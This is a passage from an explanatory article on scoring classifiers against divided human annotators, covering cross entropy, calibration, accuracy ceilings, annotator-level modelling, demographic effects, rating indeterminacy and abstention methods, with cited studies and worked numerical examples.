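| Compare the size of the mismatch between datasets | KL divergence, with many votes per item |
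| Explain the match to non-specialists | Soft accuracy, with many votes per item |
| Check whether a model knows which items divide people | Entropy correlation alongside another measure, with at least 20 votes per item |
| Score predictions of ratings | Ranked probability score |

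## When is a mismatch with annotators the model's error?

When annotators are divided, any single answer will conflict with some of their votes, so that conflict alone doesn't show that the model made an error. A model whose probabilities are far from the vote shares has predicted the annotators badly, but whether it is also wrong about the item depends on what makes a label correct. If the question is about people's reactions, such as whether a comment offends them, their judgments determine the correct label. On questions of fact, a model can be right when most annotators are wrong, and cross entropy then gives it a worse score than it would get by matching their votes.

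### The most votes that one answer can match

Suppose the population splits 60–30–10 on the bakery item. A model that predicts these shares exactly must still choose one label when it is scored on accuracy. Its best choice is entailment, which disagrees with 40% of the votes. The highest possible accuracy against individual votes is the share of votes for each item's most popular label, averaged over all items.

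Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated this ceiling for several datasets. They didn't want slips to lower it, so they tried to recover each annotator's primary label, the one that the person would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Some datasets include repeated labels from the same person. If there are two labels and a person departs from the primary one with probability f each time, two answers from that person differ with probability

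r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

One of the datasets, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments that people rated as toxic or not. People contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, so f is about 17.6% for those comments. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how well a statistical model could fit each person's ratings.

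They then scored an imaginary classifier that always picks the majority label. Its accuracy on gold labels is 100% by definition, but its accuracy against individual people's labels is lower:

| Task | Against all votes | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10H) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
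| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On the toxic comments, this classifier finds only 49% of the "toxic" primary labels. The other half are on comments that most annotators considered acceptable. A real toxicity classifier also looked much worse after the correction. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. (ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

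Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's results as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, where the imaginary classifier got 0.734. If 10% of people call one comment toxic and 40% call another toxic, a classifier that outputs only majority labels treats both as non-toxic, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. A classifier that ranks the two comments by those percentages gets 0.70. The toxicity classifier may therefore have had more room to improve than the gap between its 0.726 and the imaginary classifier's 0.734 suggests.

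Gordon and colleagues also object to cross entropy. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so even a model that predicts a 60–40 split perfectly will lead to a decision that 40% of people dislike. This is a good reason to report, alongside cross entropy, how many people would reject each decision. But a better model could not remove this disagreement, because it comes from having to make one decision for everyone.

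### Why a perfect model can look badly calibrated

The usual calibration test compares a model's confidence with how often its top label matches the gold label. This test can penalise a model for matching the spread of annotators' votes, as it did in Kohli's NLI experiments.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, applied this test to a perfect predictor of the votes. For each contested SNLI item in ChaosNLI, the predictor's probabilities were the shares of the 100 votes. Its top label always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only 75%, which gave it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, which matched the votes far less closely, had an error of 0.14, and temperature scaling reduced that to 0.03. The 75% is also the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on these items when scored against individual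 votes.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring each item separately, by comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares, or by comparing the entropies or label rankings of the two distributions. Temperature scaling looked much less impressive on the first measure. The average total variation distance (half the Manhattan distance) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the scaled model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

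For comparison, they also used 20 randomly drawn human votes per item as predictions. These had far fewer large errors than either version of RoBERTa. The comparison slightly favours the human votes, because the 20 were among the 100 they were scored against.

Calibration against majority labels still makes sense if a majority vote will decide the matter. Suppose a panel of five people rules on the bakery item. Although 60% of the population would choose entailment, it wins about 80% of the panels that reach a majority. A model that answers 60% is therefore right if it was asked what share of people would choose entailment, but wrong if it was asked how likely such a panel is to choose it.

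### When most annotators are wrong

One CIFAR-10H photo has the gold label "deer", but 33 people called it a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, use it to illustrate how disagreement can show that an image is confusing. It also shows what can go wrong when the votes are the target. Here are three possible predictions, assuming that the animal really is a deer:

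| Prediction | Dog | Deer | Horse | Cross entropy against the votes | Cross entropy against "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the votes | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Confident in dog | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 2.53 |
| Confident in deer | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.01 | 0.11 |

Against the votes, the model that confidently gives the wrong answer scores much better than the one that confidently gives the right answer.

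A model shouldn't necessarily be certain about such a blurry photo. But its uncertainty should reflect how often photos like this one show a deer, which can differ from how often people say "deer". If 80% of such photos show deer, the right probability is 0.8, even if most people label them all "dog".

Photos like this are rare in CIFAR-10H, where annotators' average accuracy was 95%. (The majority label can't have fewer votes than the gold label, so Gordon and colleagues' figure of 90.1% for the same photos is probably too low.) Mistakes were much more common in two other datasets that Uma and colleagues tested. In one, people labelled words in tweets by part of speech. In the other, LabelMe, they sorted photos into eight kinds of scene, such as forest or street. Annotators were right less than 70% of the time on average, and on 11% of items nobody chose the gold label.

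| Training labels | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: cross entropy against votes | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: cross entropy against votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 89.2% | 3.34 | 97.2% | 4.86 |
| Crowd's majority | 77.9% | 2.58 | 80.4% | 3.07 |
| Crowd's distribution | 80.0% | 1.67 | 84.9% | 1.64 |

The models trained on gold labels were the most accurate but had the worst cross entropy. On the scenes, the gold-label model was right 97% of the time, yet its cross entropy was worse than the 2.08 (in natural logarithms) that a uniform guess would get. Overconfidence explains some of this. But the models trained on majority labels also learned from single labels, and they had better cross entropy against the votes, so part of the difference probably comes from the crowd's mistakes.

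### Facts, judgments and experts

Each of these examples has a correct answer that doesn't depend on people's opinions, because a particular animal was in front of the camera. If a model disagrees with the annotators about which animal it was, researchers should check the correct answer before they count the mismatch as an error.

Whether a joke is funny to a certain audience depends on how that audience reacts. If 40% of its members laugh, a model that predicts 5% is wrong, whatever the joke's merits. Better instructions won't always make annotators agree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

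NLI can be either kind of task, depending on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure what ordinary readers infer, the 97 people who accepted the inference despite "said the report" are the standard. Those people were too lenient, and a model that chooses neutral is right, if the benchmark is meant to measure what strictly follows.

Mismatches with experts are harder to judge because experts can have two kinds of authority. Radiologists know more than laypeople about what a tumour looks like, and a biopsy can later show who was right. Researchers should score the model against the biopsy where they have one, and against the radiologists otherwise. A forum's moderators may know the rules better than other users, but they also have the power to interpret them. Their votes are the right target for predicting what the forum will remove, but not for predicting what will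 upset its users.

Experts also disagree with one another. Gordon and colleagues report that moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. An expert gold label may hide disagreement just as a crowd's majority label does, so researchers also need separate votes from several experts.

The climate news articles in Gordon and colleagues' table show why mixing up the two standards is risky. Twenty-six crowd workers and six science and journalism experts rated each article's credibility. The 62.6% ceiling comes from the crowd workers alone, so it limits how often a classifier can agree with them, not how often it can judge credibility correctly. A classifier that agreed with the experts could score well below 62.6% against the crowd workers and still be the better judge of credibility.

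Researchers with votes from both experts and a crowd can score the model against each group separately. Written explanations help where the groups conflict. Someone can check "it has antlers" against the photo, while "this would hurt my feelings" is evidence about the person who wrote it. VariErr NLI used explanations in a similar way when annotators reviewed their own labels.

### Two camps or widespread doubt?

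Even when people's judgments are the right standard, a 50–50 histogram can describe different situations. In one, half the annotators are sure that a comment is offensive and the other half are sure that it isn't. In another, every annotator is unsure and equally likely to choose either label. A model that predicts 50–50 gets the best possible cross entropy, 0.69, in both cases.

Knowing who is voting separates the two. The entropy of a vote is the sum of two parts:

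entropy of the vote = information from knowing the annotator + remaining entropy within each annotator.

With two camps, the first part is 0.69 and the second is zero, so a model given each person's views could predict every vote. If everyone is torn, the first part is zero, and that model would do no better than one given only the overall shares. Many cases lie in between. If half the annotators say yes 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, knowing which half a person is in reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0.50.

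Researchers can only measure these parts if they keep each annotator's votes separate, ideally with some repeated labels. The result of Gordon and colleagues' correction also depends on whether annotators disagree with each other or with themselves. If 60% of people always call a comment toxic and 40% never do, nobody contradicts themselves and the estimate stays at 60%. If every person calls it toxic 60% of the time, two labels from the same person differ 48% of the time, f is 0.4 and the corrected share is 100%. This fits their definition, since "toxic" is everyone's more frequent answer. But the correction removes real doubt, so the corrected shares are a poor target for a model that should predict the next vote.

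Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models that process each text once and then predict each annotator's label separately. On seven yes-or-no tasks, this did as well as or better than combining the labels before training. The models' uncertainty estimates also tracked annotators' disagreement better than those from traditional methods. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach with large language models for the LeWiDi competition.

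In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing an annotator's age, gender, race and education is enough to predict how they rate a text. They used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the text alone, on the text with the annotator's demographics, and on the text with the annotator's ID number.

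Demographics helped the model a little in predicting the labels of annotators it had seen in training, and annotator IDs helped much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. The model with IDs also reflected disagreement between annotators better than the text-only model. Neither demographics nor IDs helped for new annotators. The gains from demographics came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model could use the combination as an ID.

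An ID number can't help a model predict the labels of an annotator it wasn't trained on, but a few of that person's labels might. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that even a few labels from a person on highly controversial texts can make a personalised model much better than a general one.

### Whose votes are they?

Groups could still judge texts differently, given Orlikowski and colleagues' results. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, would call a comment offensive. That difference is big for a website that has to decide which group's view to follow. But knowing an annotator's group reduces the entropy of their label only from 0.69 to 0.67, so it barely helps predict individual labels.

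Beliefs may matter more than demographics on some topics. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies of how people's identities and beliefs relate to how they rate toxic language. More conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

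These differences affect scoring because the histogram depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of everyone else find a phrase offensive. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, 26% of the votes will be "offensive". If it makes up half of a forum's users, 50% of them will find the phrase offensive. A model that predicts 26% gets the best possible score on the benchmark, but on the forum its cross entropy is 0.82, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 50%.

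Collecting more votes from the same pool would only estimate the 26% more precisely. If the dataset records each annotator's group, researchers can report a separate score for each group or reweight the votes to match the people the model will affect. Both methods need enough annotators from each small group, and reweighting can't recover the views of people missing from the pool.

Jury learning lets the person using a classifier choose which kinds of annotators its decisions should reflect. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that content moderators in a test chose groups more diverse than the full set of annotators, and their choices changed 14% of decisions about toxicity.

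Choosing which annotators to count is partly a moral decision. Racist beliefs may produce ratings that recur in every new sample, so a model has to reproduce them to get the best cross entropy. A model that predicts nobody holds such views is wrong about the population, but a website doesn't have to follow those views when it decides what to remove.

### When annotators would accept two labels

Most benchmarks ask each annotator for exactly one label, even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that the resulting histogram can't reveal how many people would have accepted each label. If people who accept both labels choose between them at random, the following groups all produce a 50–50 split:

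| What annotators accept | Would accept "toxic" | Would accept "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept only "toxic", half only "not toxic" | 50% | 50% |
| Half accept both, a quarter only "toxic", a quarter only "not toxic" | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone accepts both | 100% | 100% |

Half the annotators in the first group, and none in the third, would say that a model that answers "toxic" is wrong. Gordon and colleagues' primary labels don't solve this problem because, as they acknowledge, a model gets no credit for a person's second choice, even if that person would have been happy with it.

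Guerdan and colleagues prove that unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit, researchers can't recover from single labels which ones people would accept. One way to specify this is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Cross entropy then works as usual, with three labels instead of two.

Researchers can let annotators select every label they find reasonable. The shares of annotators choosing each label then no longer add up to 1, so each label becomes a separate yes-or-no question. Guerdan and colleagues score these with squared error, though a separate cross entropy for each label would also work. They warn that selecting every reasonable label may take annotators more effort and so cost more.

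Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when researchers choose a language model to rate the output of other AI systems. Across 11 tasks and nine models, they found that standard methods based on single labels sometimes picked a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method picked.

The size of that loss depends on an assumption about what else people would have accepted, which the researchers had to simulate because the datasets contained only single labels from people. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. Among measures based on single labels, KL divergence in the usual direction did best, and it was nearly as good as the researchers' own measure until that chance reached about 20% to 30%. Cross entropy also did better in the usual direction than in reverse.

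A full set of new labels may not be necessary. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that both kinds of label were available for just 100 items. That let them estimate how people choose between acceptable labels, and their method worked almost as well as with complete information.

Annotators may accept two labels because the item lacks context or because nobody has defined the concept properly. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls the first ambiguity and the second vagueness. More context could settle whether the man in the bakery item works there, but it wouldn't settle how many people a stadium must hold to "hold many people".

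### Does the model know that people disagree?

A model's 50–50 prediction is just as hard to interpret. It might reflect real ambiguity in the item or missing knowledge, such as what a sarangi is. If the votes happen to split evenly, the prediction gets a perfect KL divergence of zero either way.

Extra information can help distinguish gaps in what the model has learned from ambiguity in the item. Giving the model a dictionary entry for "sarangi" should change its prediction only if it hadn't learned the word. Researchers can also train several copies of a model on different samples of the data. If the copies make confident but conflicting predictions, the uncertainty comes from limited training data. If they all predict 50–50, the item may be ambiguous, though the copies could also all be missing the same information.

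The simplest check for a whole benchmark is to report results separately by level of annotator agreement. If everyone would choose the same label for an item, the item isn't ambiguous, so all of a 50–50 prediction's cross entropy of 0.69 is mismatch. A model that does well on contested items and badly on clear ones has probably learned to hedge.

This check needs more than a handful of votes per item. If 80% of people would choose one label, five annotators will still be unanimous about a third of the time, so some items that look clear will be contested. The result also depends on the votes being right, because annotators can all be wrong about a fact.

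*Crowd-Calibrator* made this comparison for hate speech, using a RoBERTa model and posts with at most five votes each. When trained on majority labels, the model was usually very confident, even when annotators disagreed or its answer didn't match the majority. When it was trained on vote distributions, its confidence varied more. On unanimous posts, it was mostly confident when it was right and less so when it was wrong. On disputed posts, this difference was much smaller, and the model was still often confident.

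The researchers therefore trained a second model to estimate how people would vote. The first model answers if its probabilities are close to that estimate and abstains otherwise. This worked better than existing abstention methods on NLI, where the second model learned from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, and about as well on hate speech. But the method assumes that the crowd is a good guide. On the deer photo, a model that gave "deer" a high probability would abstain if the estimate of the votes were accurate.
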